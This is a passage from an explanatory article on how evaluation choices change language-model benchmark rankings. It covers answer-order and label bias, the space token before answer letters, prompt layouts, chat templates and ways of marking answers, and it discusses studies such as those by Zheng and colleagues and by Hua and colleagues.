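| All at A | 100.0 | 62.0 |
| All at D | 60.0 | 100.0 |

If 30 percent of these answers in the benchmark are at A and 20 percent are at D, X leads by 2.4 points. Reordering the options to spread the answers evenly puts Y ahead by 1.5 points. A random shuffle spreads them evenly only on average, so about one shuffle in eight would still put X ahead.

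Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, created the extreme cases with real models. They moved every correct answer in MMLU to the same letter and tested six models without few-shot examples. Four of them scored as follows, in percent:

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
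| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B-Instruct have opposite biases. LLaMA leads by 29.9 points when every correct answer is at A and trails by 27.9 when every correct answer is at D. Each of the four placements puts a different model first, although the lead at B is only 0.1 points. No real benchmark is this lopsided, so the table shows the strength of the biases, not the likely error in a normal MMLU ranking. *When Benchmarks are Targets*, by Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, found that models still moved by up to eight places after less extreme changes, which were reordering the options or changing how the answer was selected.

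### Telling position bias from label bias

Rotating the texts can't separate the two biases, because "A" stays on the first line. Researchers have to break the link between letter and line. The radiator question shows what each kind of change would reveal:

| Change | Lines in the prompt | Choice of a model that prefers the first line | Choice of a model that prefers "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A. heat, B. light, C. solar, D. electrical | heat | heat |
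| Move the texts | A. electrical, B. heat, C. light, D. solar | electrical | electrical |
| Move the labels | B. heat, D. light, A. solar, C. electrical | heat | solar |
| Move whole lines | D. electrical, A. heat, B. light, C. solar | electrical | heat |
| Remove the labels | heat, light, solar, electrical | heat | no preference |

Zheng and colleagues moved the labels in one experiment and removed them in another. They calculated a model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D, and used the standard deviation of the four figures as their measure of bias. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points in the normal format, 5.1 with the labels moved and 1.0 with the labels removed. They concluded that the preference was mainly for the label.

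The result was less clear for other models. Without the labels, LLaMA-30B's figure fell only from 8.5 to 7.0, and LLaMA-2-70B's rose from 4.1 to 4.9. Removing the labels also forced the researchers to score the open models differently, by comparing the probabilities of the full option texts, so the labels weren't the only thing that changed.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), by contrast, describes models' bias among answer options as mainly positional. The experiment used legal questions with the question hidden, so that models had only the options to go by. Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided the first option, choosing it 9.2 percent of the time with Latin letters, 9.8 percent with Cyrillic letters and 9.0 percent with digits. Amazon's Nova Pro also changed little, choosing it 18.0, 14.7 and 18.2 percent of the time. If these preferences came from the token "A", new labels should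 have changed them more.

But "1" starts a series just as "A" does, so a model that avoids whichever label comes first would give the same results. Only putting the labels out of order could rule this out. Doing so also makes the prompt odd, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 67.2 to 63.9 percent when Zheng and colleagues tried it. Which bias dominates probably differs between models.

### Why some answers flip and others don't

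A model biased toward one letter doesn't choose it for every question. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, looked for the questions on which order matters. They used the correct answers to find, for each question, the order that most helped the model and the order that most hurt it. On a set of logical deduction problems, GPT-4 scored 92.3 percent in the original order, 97.3 with the best orders and 84.2 with the worst, a gap of 13.1 points. Its gap on abstract algebra was 53 points. For InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, the gap on logical deduction was 74.1 points.

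The method picks a separate order for every question, so an evaluator who shuffles a benchmark once would never see differences this large. The 13.1-point difference means that GPT-4 answered about 13 percent of the questions correctly in one order and incorrectly in another.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka argue that a model changes its answer when the options are reordered because it is uncertain between its top two or three choices, and position then affects which one it picks. One such question was what most items in retail stores are even when they are on sale, and the options included both "overpriced" and "expensive". The researchers had no access to the models' probabilities, so they asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer. The models replied yes for over 94 percent of the questions where the answer had changed. This is weak evidence without the same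 figure for questions where the answer did not change.

Ok and colleagues provided better evidence from 41 open models and 12 benchmarks. They compared the gap between a model's two most probable letters on questions where its answer flipped and on questions where it didn't. In a typical test, a randomly chosen flipping question had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen stable one 85 percent of the time. The figure was 76 percent among questions that a model got wrong in every order, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern.

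The flip rate, the share of questions that flip across the rotations, limits how far a ranking can move. A model's score can't differ between two rotations by more than its flip rate, so the gap between two models can't change by more than the sum of their flip rates. A question can flip only if the model gets it wrong in at least one rotation, so high accuracy limits the flip rate. With four options, a model that averages 95 percent accuracy can flip on at most 20 percent of questions. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) summarizes a study in which Tamba tried every order of the options on four commercial models and could detect position bias only at accuracies between about 60 and 95 percent. The bias is therefore hard to detect on a test that the models find very easy.

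### Current models

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment of moving all of MMLU's correct answers to one letter. The table gives the difference in points between each model's best and worst letter, with separate thinking modes turned off.

| Model | Direct answer, no examples | Direct answer, five examples | Step by step, no examples | Step by step, five examples |
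|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the difference for most models, but GPT-5.2's difference was largest when the prompt included five reasoned examples. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had found that asking for step-by-step reasoning did little for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Differences were often larger in other languages. GPT-5.2's was 20.8 points in Chinese, even with step-by-step reasoning.

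Li and colleagues also turned on DeepSeek-V3.2's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length in writing before it answers. This reduced the bias further, and they call such models almost immune. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions, *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found that moving the options or the correct answer shifted reasoning models' scores, mostly by more than 5 points. Both findings can be true if reasoning helps by reducing the model's uncertainty, because more uncertainty remains on harder questions. Some of the GPQA shifts may also be chance, because the test is so small.

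In newer commercial models, some flips are random and would occur even if the options stayed in the same order. Ok and colleagues tested three models on 535 MMLU questions, comparing two runs in different orders with two runs in the same order. GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.6 percent of its answers when the order changed and 1.7 percent when it didn't. GPT-5.6 Terra changed 6.7 percent and 6.2 percent. Only GPT-6 Luna flipped clearly more often after reordering, at 21.0 percent compared with 16.8 percent. Researchers who report flips for such models without repeating the original prompt will attribute random changes to the order.

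Order seems to matter more when a question has no correct answer. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) had models choose which of two qualities a future update should improve. Swapping their order changed the winner for 18.8 percent of pairs with GPT-5.6 Terra and 46.2 percent with Claude Sonnet 5. Large samples can reveal biases too small to matter much. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Claude chose the first of five options in 22.1 percent of 29,580 answers about escalation, compared with the 20 percent expected from an unbiased model. Models that judge other models' answers are also biased by order, and *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a far larger bias in Qwen 3 8B than in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

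### Remedies and their cost

Evaluators can remove or reduce the bias without knowing whether it comes from the position or the label. The figures below give the compute needed for four options, as multiples of a single run.

| Remedy | Cost | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all orders | 24 | No dependence on order remains |
| Average over the four rotations | 4 | Reverses 5 of 190 pairs among the 20 models of Zheng and colleagues |
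| Count only answers that are right in the original order and after a shuffle | 3 (with two shuffles) | Reverses 1 of 45 pairs among ten models |
| Combine each order with its reverse | 2 | Cuts the pairs that reverse between rotations from 15.4% to 10.6% |
| Estimate the bias and divide it out | 1.15 | Leaves that share at 15.4% |

In the invented example, rotating the options puts each correct answer at A once in four runs. Averaged over those runs, X gets a quarter of its guesses right and scores 70.0, and Y scores 71.5, regardless of where the correct answers were originally. With five options, averaging over the rotations takes 5 runs, and averaging over all orders takes 120.

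Testing only the four rotations misses some flips. On the models that Ok and colleagues ran in all 24 orders, 37.7 percent of answers flipped across those rotations and 47.2 percent across the full set. But the combinations of model and benchmark ranked almost identically by either flip rate, so running all 24 orders adds little to a comparison.

Zheng and colleagues averaged the probabilities for each option text and then chose one answer, instead of averaging four scores. This works like a vote and can raise accuracy. On MMLU, it added 4.9 points on average and raised LLaMA-13B from 34.6 to 47.7 percent. The resulting score measures the model's accuracy with four attempts, which differs from its usual accuracy. In all five pairs of models that changed order, the two had originally scored within 1.3 points of each other.

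When probabilities aren't available, evaluators can ask each question with the options in several orders and take the model's most common answer. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka did this with ten random orders, which raised GPT-4's accuracy by at most 2.0 points and InstructGPT's by up to 8.0. In *PageRecall*, voting over three orders raised the score from 85.4 to 90.2 percent, but only two answers changed.

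Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, shuffled MMLU's answer options twice. For each shuffle, they counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in both the original and the shuffled version, then averaged the two results. Llama-3-70B-Instruct fell from 80.3 to 75.3 (a relative drop of 6.2 percent), and Falcon-40B-Instruct from 54.7 to 39.8 (27.2 percent).

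A score that requires two right answers can never be higher than the original one, so the drop in all ten models is weaker evidence of poor robustness than the paper suggests. The differences between models are more informative. Llama-2-70B's lead over Llama-3-8B-Instruct shrank from 2.6 points to 0.8. The only pair to change places was Mixtral-8x7B and its instruction-tuned version, which were 0.2 points apart both before and after.

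The drops were larger on problem-solving subjects such as high school mathematics, reaching 42.9 percent for Gemma-7B. Gupta and colleagues note that MMLU usually lists its options in a logical order, such as smallest number to largest, and that shuffling destroys this order. Some of the drop could therefore have occurred because shuffling made the questions harder, or because the model had memorized the original version.

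A stricter rule would count a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in all four rotations. X and Y would then score exactly 60 and 62 percent, the shares of questions they can answer without guessing, because a model that always guesses the same letter is wrong in at least three of the four rotations.

**Estimating the bias.** The correction by Zheng and colleagues, called PriDe, assumes that the probability a model gives to a letter is proportional to its general liking for that letter times its belief in the text beside it. Over the rotations, every text appears once beside every letter, so the beliefs contribute equally to each letter and cancel out. What remains is the liking:

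$$P_{\text{prior}}(i)\;\propto\;\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{n}P_k(i)\Big)^{1/n}$$

where *P*ₖ(*i*) is the probability of letter *i* in rotation *k*, and *n* is the number of options.

Suppose a question has two options, and a model assigns probabilities of 0.45 to A and 0.55 to B. When the option texts are swapped, it assigns 0.35 to A and 0.65 to B, so it chooses B both times. The formula estimates the model's bias toward the labels as about 0.40 for A and 0.60 for B. Dividing the original probabilities by these estimates gives 1.13 for A and 0.92 for B, so the corrected choice is A. In the swapped order, the results are 0.88 for A and 1.08 for B, so the corrected choice is B, which is now the label of the same text.

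PriDe makes this estimate on 5 percent of the questions and uses the average to correct the rest, so it runs the model an average of 0.95 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.15 times per question. On ARC Challenge, it lowered the standard deviation between letters by an average of 5.6 points and raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Averaging over rotations lowered the standard deviation by 8.6 points and raised accuracy by 5.7. PriDe's correction can also increase the standard deviation, which rose from 4.1 to 5.7 for LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU.

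### Why a cheap correction can leave the ranking unstable

PriDe reduces the bias toward particular letters but hardly changes how often answers flip. Ok and colleagues show why a single bias score can hide this. A common score is the standard deviation of the shares of answers that go to each letter. When every option appears equally often at each position,

bias score = flip rate × skew

where the skew measures how unevenly the answers to flipping questions fall on the letters. A model that flips on 40 percent of questions with a skew of 0.05 gets the same score, 0.02, as one that flips on 10 percent with a skew of 0.20.

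PriDe mainly lowers the skew. The alternative in the table multiplies each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order and picks the option with the largest product. This mainly lowers the flip rate. Both methods reduce the difference in accuracy between the best and worst letter for the correct answers, from 16.7 points to 9.6 with PriDe and 8.2 with the product. But only the product reduces the share of model pairs that change order between rotations. A likely reason is that when the correct answers are spread fairly evenly, a preference for one letter helps and hurts accuracy by about the same amount in every rotation. The ranking then depends more on which questions flip, and PriDe leaves those flips in place.

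Reversal pairs A with D and B with C, so the product cancels a steady preference for earlier letters but not a preference for A and D over B and C. It raised average accuracy by 2.8 points, but it also added 6.2 points to the share of questions on which models chose the same wrong answer in every rotation.

Developers can also train models to reduce this sensitivity. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for giving the same answer in every order, and reports less bias on seven benchmarks. This helps the people who use that model, but an evaluator comparing other companies' models still has to do the extra runs.

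## Spaces, tokenization and the layout of the template

An evaluator can end a prompt in "Answer:" with or without a trailing space. If the model answers D, the finished text reads "Answer: D" either way. But the harness compares different tokens for the two prompts, and this is enough to change which model ranks first on MMLU.

### The space before the answer

A typical tokenizer's vocabulary contains most letters twice, once alone and once with a space in front. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" is token 35 and "␣D" is token 423, so the model computes a separate probability for each.

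If the prompt ends with the colon, the model still has to predict the space, so the harness compares the four tokens that combine a space with an answer letter. If the prompt already includes the space, the tokenizer makes it a separate token and the model predicts only the bare letter.

| Convention | Last tokens of the prompt | Tokens the harness compares |
|---|---|---|
| Joined space | "Answer", ":" | "␣A", "␣B", "␣C", "␣D" |
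| Separate space | "Answer", ":", "␣" | "A", "B", "C", "D" |

There is an argument for each convention. Separating the space lets the model answer with the same tokens that begin the lines of the option list, "A", "B", "C" and "D". Joining it gives the answer its normal form, because a tokenizer that receives the whole line "Answer: D" produces "␣D". A lone space token before a letter should therefore be rare in training text. The original MMLU code joins the space to the letter, several later studies separate it, and Hugging Face's harness, Lighteval, does one or the other depending on the dataset.

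*Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, 2025) compared the two conventions on 15 open models and six multiple-choice benchmarks. Joining the space raised the score in 89 of the 90 combinations of model and benchmark and left it unchanged in the other. On MMLU the average gain was 1.0 point, but gains ranged from 0.1 points for Mistral 7B to 2.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the models. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions.

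| Model | MMLU, separate | MMLU, joined | TruthfulQA, separate | TruthfulQA, joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3 | 82.6 | 73.6 | 75.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.9 | 83.2 | 63.3 | 75.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 77.3 | 77.7 | 67.3 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.2 | 76.6 | 57.6 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 63.9 | 43.9 | 46.0 |

The largest change was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B on TruthfulQA. (The paper's text attributes it to HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, but its full table shows a gain of only 1.3 points there.)

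Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues emphasize that the best model on MMLU changes from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to Qwen 2.5 72B. That reversal is weak, because Llama leads by only 0.4 points and Qwen by 0.6, and each lead has a standard error of about 0.3 by the rule of thumb given earlier. Only one other pair of the 15 models changes order, so the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.99. The reversal on TruthfulQA is more convincing, because Qwen 2.5 72B trails Mistral Small 24B by 4.0 points with a separate space and leads it by 6.8 with a joined one, and the standard error is about 1.6.

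Further tests on Llama 3.1 8B help explain the effect. When the options were numbered 1 to 4, both conventions scored exactly 62.2 percent. Llama's tokenizer always splits "␣1" into a space and a digit, so the two prompts lead to the same comparison. This confirms that tokenization causes the difference. Another test added a space before each label in the option list, so that the list contained the same tokens as the joined answers. If matching the list helped, the joined score should have risen, but it fell from 63.9 to 63.3. Step-by-step reasoning before the answer reduced the gain from joining the space to 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

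The paper describes the effect as larger than that of changing the option order. This is true of its five random shuffles, which moved the joined score by about a point, but random shuffles hide most of a model's bias toward particular letters.

The space also affected calibration, which is how well a model's stated probabilities match its accuracy. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts the answers into groups by the probability the model gave them, here ten groups, and averages the gap between probability and accuracy:

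$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\,\big|$$

where *n*ₘ is the number of answers in group *m*, *N* is the total, and the other two terms are the group's accuracy and average probability. If a model gives 80 percent to each answer in a group and gets 70 percent of them right, that group's gap is 10 points. On MMLU, joining the space lowered the error for 12 of the 15 models, and for Gemma 3 4B it fell from 7.4 to 1.7 points.

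The study recommends joining the space to the answer letter and comparing models only in that setup. This is sensible after "Answer:", where it rarely lowers a model's score, but it doesn't suit every prompt. At the start of a chat reply, no colon precedes the answer, and a model would normally begin with the bare letter. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored three Qwen3 models at that position with both kinds of token. The option chosen by scoring the bare letters always matched the answer the model wrote freely, wherever the researchers could extract one. Using the spaced letters instead changed the chosen option on 2 to 4 percent of questions.

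### The same content in four layouts

Larger changes to the layout can affect scores more than the space does. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved the answer options above the question, Llama 3.1 8B lost about 16 points on MMLU with either convention for the space.

In *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, He, Rungta and colleagues (2024) reformatted whole prompts. They divided each prompt into a role for the model, instructions, examples, a description of the output and the question, then wrote these parts as plain text, under Markdown headings, as a YAML list or as a JSON object (YAML and JSON are common data formats). They tested four OpenAI models from 2023. The table gives the scores of three of them, in percent, on MMLU and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

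| Layout | GPT-3.5, MMLU | GPT-4, MMLU | GPT-4 Turbo, MMLU | GPT-3.5, HumanEval | GPT-4, HumanEval | GPT-4 Turbo, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 54.5 | 80.6 | 81.0 | 40.2 | 76.2 | 82.9 |
| Markdown | 50.0 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 54.3 | 75.6 | 86.6 |
| YAML | 56.4 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 42.7 | 68.3 | 85.4 |
| JSON | 59.7 | 77.8 | 73.9 | 59.8 | 22.0 | 86.6 |

On MMLU, JSON was the best layout for GPT-3.5 and the worst for both GPT-4 models. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 shrank from 31 points in Markdown to 18 in JSON, but GPT-4 stayed ahead. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 by 38 points in JSON but scored lower in every other layout. The reversal is weak evidence of which model programs better, because GPT-4, when given JSON, usually wrote out its reasoning and stopped before producing any code. Reading a few of its responses would have been enough to notice this.

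To measure whether a good layout for one model suits another, He and colleagues collected each model's best layouts, including any statistically tied for first. For each pair of models, they divided the number of layouts in both sets by the number in either set (intersection over union). This ratio was often below 0.2 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models and above 0.7 between the two versions of GPT-3.5. The ratio is crude with only four layouts, since it can only be 0 or 1 when each model has a single best layout.

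There are two reasons to be cautious about the study. Its summary mentions variation of up to 40 percent in code translation, but the largest difference between layouts for GPT-3.5 in the results is from 66.5 to 78.4, or 18 percent. The prompts also differed slightly in content. In a task that asks for the names in financial documents, the printed YAML version lacks the instruction for documents without any names, which the other three include. YAML was the worst layout for GPT-3.5 on this task and the best for both GPT-4 models, so the omission can't fully explain the differences between layouts.

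Later studies have mostly found small average differences. *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (2025) gave ten models a checklist for medical reviews in Markdown, JSON, XML or plain text, and average accuracy stayed between 78.7 and 79.7 percent. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested how well five recent models followed 10 to 160 instructions at once. Neither Markdown nor plain text was consistently better, though one Qwen model did better with plain text at five of the six instruction counts, by up to 4.8 points.

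Averages over models show the format effect but not the interaction. McMillan (2026), in *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, published the results for each model. Eleven models wrote database queries after searching files that described the database in YAML, Markdown, JSON or TOON, a compact newer format. The average ranged from 72.3 to 75.4 percent, and the differences were not significant. Five of the models scored as follows:

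| Model | YAML | Markdown | JSON | TOON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92 | 86 | 88 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84 | 72 | 73 | 75 |
| Kimi K2 | 82 | 71 | 77 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73 | 80 | 79 | 70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58 | 71 | 51 | 63 |

Kimi K2 leads DeepSeek-V3.2 by nine points in YAML and trails it by nine in Markdown. With a single run of about 100 questions per cell, that 18-point swing is nearly three standard errors. But eleven models and four layouts allow 330 such comparisons, and chance alone would produce one or two swings this large. The 25-point swing between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick is harder to explain by chance, though Haiku stays ahead in both layouts. Claude Opus 4.5 is first in every layout, tied with Gemini 2.5 Pro in JSON. The layout also affected how easily a model could search the files, so skill with the search tool may explain part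 of the interaction between model and layout.

The best format still differs between models when the task is only to read. *Prompt Orchestration Markup Language* (2025) searched for the best styling of questions about tables and found a different combination of styles for each model. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best with tab-separated tables, DeepSeek V3 with HTML and GPT-4o Mini with Markdown.

### Whether a good template transfers

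It is hard to tell from four layouts how far models agree on what works. Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) compared many more in *Mind Your Format*. They built text classification templates from four parts: the words around the input, the words around the answer, the separator between the two and the separator between examples. Combining these gave 216 templates for movie reviews and 168 for each of three other datasets. Some of the changes replace words, such as "sentiment:" with "It was", and the grammar of Sclar and colleagues would not allow this.

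The researchers ran 19 base models on 30 random templates per dataset and compared each model's ten best. Two random sets of ten would share three or four templates, for an intersection over union of about 0.2. Only a few pairs of models on any dataset exceeded 0.5, which requires at least seven shared templates. Overlap was often low between models from the same family too.

The measure somewhat overstates the disagreement. On average, a model's tenth-best template achieved about 90 percent of the model's best score, so a template can drop out of the top ten with little loss in score. The disagreement still shows that an evaluator who tunes a template on one model gives that model an advantage. The researchers also found no part that they could safely rule out. "It was" was the best wording for the answer on Llama 2 70B and among the worst on Falcon 40B, while Falcon's best template contained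 "sentiment:", which did poorly in most other combinations.

Templates also altered comparisons between prompting methods. The standard method, likelihood scoring, picks the label the model finds most probable given the text. Calibration corrects for the labels the model favors when the text is a meaningless placeholder. The channel method picks the label that makes the text most probable. The papers that introduced such methods tested them with entirely different templates, so a reported gain might come from the template rather than the method.

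On movie reviews with two examples, Llama 2 70B averaged 83 percent with the standard method and 88 with calibration, but the standard deviations across templates and examples were 14 and 13 points. Voronov and colleagues then averaged the label probabilities over five templates before choosing a label. This raised the standard method to 95 percent and calibration to 94, eliminating calibration's five-point lead. On Falcon 40B, calibration's lead shrank from eight points to two. Two methods for choosing better examples often did worse than picking examples at random when the templates were also drawn at random.

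The ensemble costs five runs per question and, like voting over option orders, measures a model with several attempts instead of one.

### Running a model with the wrong chat template

A base model has learned only to continue text. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on conversations laid out in a chat template. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that all of this later training relies on the template, which is usually a short program stored with the tokenizer. Templates vary between developers. The five models in *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026), each from a different company, use five different templates, and DeepSeek-7B-Chat's is little more than the words "User:" and "Assistant:".

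One might expect a base model to do worst with no template, since nothing then tells it that an answer should follow. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found the opposite for Qwen2.5-Math. They tested two base models on five mathematics benchmarks with the bare question, with Qwen's template and with the template of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which describes a conversation and asks for reasoning and answer in separate tags. They also tried a prompt with four solved examples. The average scores, in percent, were these:

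| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four solved examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |

The 7B model scored 60 percent higher when given only the question than when given the usual four examples. The R1 template reversed the ranking of the two models. With that template, the 7B model solved none of the 500 problems in the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 69.0 percent without a template.

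The model still had its mathematical ability. When Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5B model further by rewarding correct answers, it reached about 40 percent with any of the three templates, given suitable training questions. A poor template at the start therefore makes the gain from training look larger. They suggest that Qwen's developers included text that joined questions and answers in the original training data, so a question without a template resembles the start of a document the model was trained on. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers had no access to the data and present the explanation as a hypothesis.

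On a set of 500 problems, Llama and DeepSeek base models answered more often with the R1 template than without a template, while the Qwen2.5 models always answered when given only the question. A comparison of base models therefore favors Qwen if it uses no template, and Llama and DeepSeek if it uses the R1 template.

A model's own chat template can also lower its scores. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on 200 mathematics questions each, keeping the rest of the prompt fixed, and all six did worse with their own templates than without them. An earlier study that it tried to reproduce had used templates for three Qwen models but not for LLaMA-3.2-3B, so any comparison between LLaMA and the Qwen models mixed the effect of the model with the effect of the template.

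Sometimes the template changes models' scores without changing their order. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) measured how well Qwen2.5 models agreed with a reference ranking of answers. The chat template greatly increased the margins of two instruction-tuned models, but these models were ahead of their base versions at every size with or without it.

Even with the right template, a space or special token that is hard to see in the printed prompt can distort a model's results. Guo and colleagues asked models to predict how many of 100 readers would answer a quoted question correctly. Mistral's template leaves out the space before the reply, and on 47 percent of the items the model's most probable first token was a letter answering the quoted question instead of a number. Adding the space reduced this to 2 percent. Llama 3.1 uses a special token to mark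 the beginning of every document. According to *Ambient LLMs* (2026), the evaluation suite OLMES leaves this token out by default, which causes a Llama model trained with it to produce degenerate output. A researcher who missed the setting would rank the model far too low.

The text inside the template has to suit the model as well. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) criticizes the chat version of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, in EleutherAI's harness. This version adds "Let's think step by step" to the conversation, but Qwen 3 learned to reason between special thinking markers, which the prompt does not accommodate. The paper does not measure how much the mismatch lowers scores.

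## How the answer is read and marked

A prompt's format can change a model's score by changing the model's answer or by causing the harness to misread an unchanged answer. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that misreading accounts for much of the sensitivity that earlier studies reported. They are largely right about one common way of marking multiple-choice questions, but when people mark the answers, they still find some that change with the prompt.

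### Three ways to mark one reply

Take the radiator question again, with the options in the order "A. electrical", "B. heat", "C. light", "D. solar". Suppose a model would reply, "A radiator warms the air around it, so the energy is heat." This reply is correct, but only one of the three usual marking methods accepts it.

| Method | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood scoring over letters | The harness compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. The model is about to write "A radiator", so A is the most probable. | "electrical", wrong |
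| Generation scoring with a pattern | The harness searches the reply for "answer is" followed by a letter. | no answer found, wrong |
| LLM judge | A second model gets the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decides whether the two answers match. | "heat", right |

Real patterns have fallbacks for replies like this one. According to *ABCD* (2026), the code for MMLU-Pro first looks for "answer is" and a letter from A to J. If that fails, it can take the last standalone capital letter in that range, which here would be the "A" in "A radiator". The fallbacks matter more for some models than for others. On MMLU-Pro, the first of *ABCD*'s own patterns matched more than 95 percent of outputs for most models, but only 70 to 80 percent for two DeepSeek models. The rule that at first misread GPT-4o's answers in the delimiter study was a pattern of this kind.

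Likelihood scoring can also compare the full option texts instead of the letters. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every extra token lowers it and long options tend to lose. Evaluators often correct for this by averaging the logarithms over the length *L* of the option:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log P(t_i \mid \text{prompt},\, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

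Suppose one option is a single token with probability 0.05, and another has four tokens with probabilities 0.1, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The long option's probabilities multiply to 0.034, so the short option wins. With length normalization, the long option wins because the geometric mean of its token probabilities is 0.43. Normalization can overcorrect in favor of long options, because the end of a familiar phrase is easy to predict from its beginning. Some harnesses divide the log probability by the number of characters instead of tokens, which can change the winner again.

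### Seven models, six benchmarks, twelve templates

Hua and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They had GPT-4o paraphrase the original prompts into twelve templates. The templates vary the wording of the instructions as well as the labels and layout, so the study covers more than formatting.

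For each benchmark, the researchers ranked the models under every template, then averaged the Spearman correlations between rankings over all 66 pairs of templates. They did this once with conventional marking and once with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. Conventional marking used likelihood scoring on the three multiple-choice benchmarks (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond) and applied rules to written answers on the others.

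| Benchmark | Models compared | Conventional marking | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | Llama and 3 commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | all 7 | none available | 0.81 |

(The paper's text gives 0.40 for NarrativeQA under conventional marking, but its table gives 0.59.)

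With only four models, swapping two neighbors in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. An average of 0.92 therefore equals about two such swaps for every five pairs of templates, while 0.30 is closer to random ordering than to a stable ranking. Hua and colleagues also report that changing the labels from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of the four open models on ARC-Challenge, presumably under likelihood scoring.

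Individual scores became steadier too. Across the twelve templates, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25 to 90 percent under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range with the judge as 17 points, which is impossible for twelve scores with so small a standard deviation. It may be a misprint for 1.7.)

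The paper also gives correlations for all seven models when marked by the judge, and these are higher, at 0.95 on ARC-Challenge and 0.90 on GPQA Diamond. They aren't comparable with the likelihood figures, which cover only the open models. On ARC-Challenge, all three commercial models score higher on average than all four open ones, and models that far apart seldom change places in the ranking.

### Two changes at once

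On the multiple-choice benchmarks, Hua and colleagues replaced likelihoods with written answers and gave those answers to a judge. Because they made both changes at once, the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the judge.

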